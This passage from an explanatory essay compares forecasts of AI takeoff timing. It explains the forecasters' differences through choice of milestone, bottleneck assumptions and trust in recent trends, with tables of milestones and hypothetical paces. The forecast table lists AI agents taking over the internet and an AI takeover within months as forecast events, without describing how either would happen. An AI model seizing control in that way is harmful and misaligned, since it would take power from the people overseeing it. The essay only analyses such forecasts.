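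Erdil also points to bottlenecks, arguing in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) that additional AI researchers would soon run short of computing power for experiments. Even so, he expects rapid progress, with AI able by the end of 2027 to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, found much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May, it asked a panel when AI would be able to outperform 90 percent of professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Assuming this happens this century, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting competitions.

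### Where the disagreement comes from

Set side by side, the forecasts concern quite different events.

| | Milestone | Date or probability | Method | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI agents able to take over the internet | 6 to 12 months from September 2026 | Judgement, with inside knowledge | The recent acceleration continues |
| Pachocki | AI increasingly drives its own development | The next few years | OpenAI's internal results | The present speed can be sustained |
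| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | Growth model and extrapolation | AI's 1.7-fold speed-up is real and growing |
| Cotra | Superintelligence | Within a year, if acceleration compounds | Extrapolation from METR's report | Better AI outpaces harder ideas |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Comparison with mathematics | Results in AI research are cheap enough to check |
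| Christiano | AI takeover | Possible within 6 to 12 months | Judgement about the current pace | Safety work does not catch up |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | Judgement about missing inputs | Experiments need more chips |
| Naam | A self-sustaining feedback loop | Not soon | Estimate of the loop's strength | Returns keep diminishing |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Large economic effects | Decades | History of other technologies | Organisations adapt slowly |

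How much the choice of milestone matters depends on what one believes about bottlenecks. The next table shows the number of years until a milestone arrives, starting from METR's doubled pace. I made up the distances to the milestones, which are measured in years of progress at the old rate.

| What happens to the pace | 3 years away at the old rate | 8 years away | 20 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
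| Falls back to the old rate | 3.0 | 8.0 | 20 |
| Stays at twice the old rate | 1.5 | 4.0 | 10 |
| Doubles again every year | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Doubles again every six months | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Moving from the nearest milestone to the farthest adds eight and a half years to the forecast if the pace stays at twice the old rate, but only two if the pace doubles every year. People who expect continuing acceleration, unlike those who expect bottlenecks, can therefore treat a superhuman researcher and superintelligence as arriving at almost the same time. Beliefs about bottlenecks change the forecast by about two years for the nearest milestone and by 18 years for the farthest.

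Narayanan and Kapoor forecast decades and Amodei forecasts months, but most of that apparent gap comes from their using different milestones. Different milestones also explain some of the gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil, though their probabilities for the same event still differ by a factor of about two and a half. They do not explain the gap between the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The panel's milestone, outperforming 90 percent of professionals, should be easier to reach than the AI Futures Project's, outperforming the top experts. Yet the panel's median dates are about 20 years later than the dates to which Lifland and colleagues give roughly even odds.

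Timing accounts for part of that gap. The panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results and before METR's report, which was the biggest reason the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward. The rest probably comes from how much people trust a recent trend. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate from a speed-up that has lasted about a year. Someone who gives more weight to longer periods, or to the many technologies that were slow to change the world, will expect some unforeseen obstacle to get in the way.

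Past errors don't show which habit is better. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and may have done so again, but the AI 2027 scenario predicted faster progress than occurred on most of its measures.

A better-designed question could separate these causes. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a 2025 pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, 8 forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters had to assume that AI matched top human researchers on a set of AI research tasks by 2027, then estimate the probability of a more than threefold acceleration. Because they all assumed the same milestone and date, any remaining disagreement must be about what happens next.

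### Does the length of the program still matter?

Almost none of these forecasts depends on the length of the AI's code. The AI Futures Project extrapolates from programmers' speed, revenue, research taste and test scores, and Cotra extrapolates from the pace of progress at one company.

Patel's view still depends on ideas being simple, but in a different way. He thinks persistent people could make a great many improvements to AI by combining what is already known, as happened with the transformer. This requires the remaining improvements to be easy to state and test. Naam, Garicano and Imas believe such improvements get harder to find, which is close to Robin Hanson's old argument that progress takes thousands of small insights.

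Short methods are also easier to steal. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China could probably obtain the recipe for training it, and perhaps the finished model. Simplicity would then shorten the leader's advantage without changing how fast the first system improves.

Steven Byrnes, the main exception, expects a simple brain-like algorithm to replace language models. Such an algorithm would not have to follow any trend in language models' speed, revenue or test scores. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously can infer little from Anthropic's progress about when takeoff will start or how long it will last.
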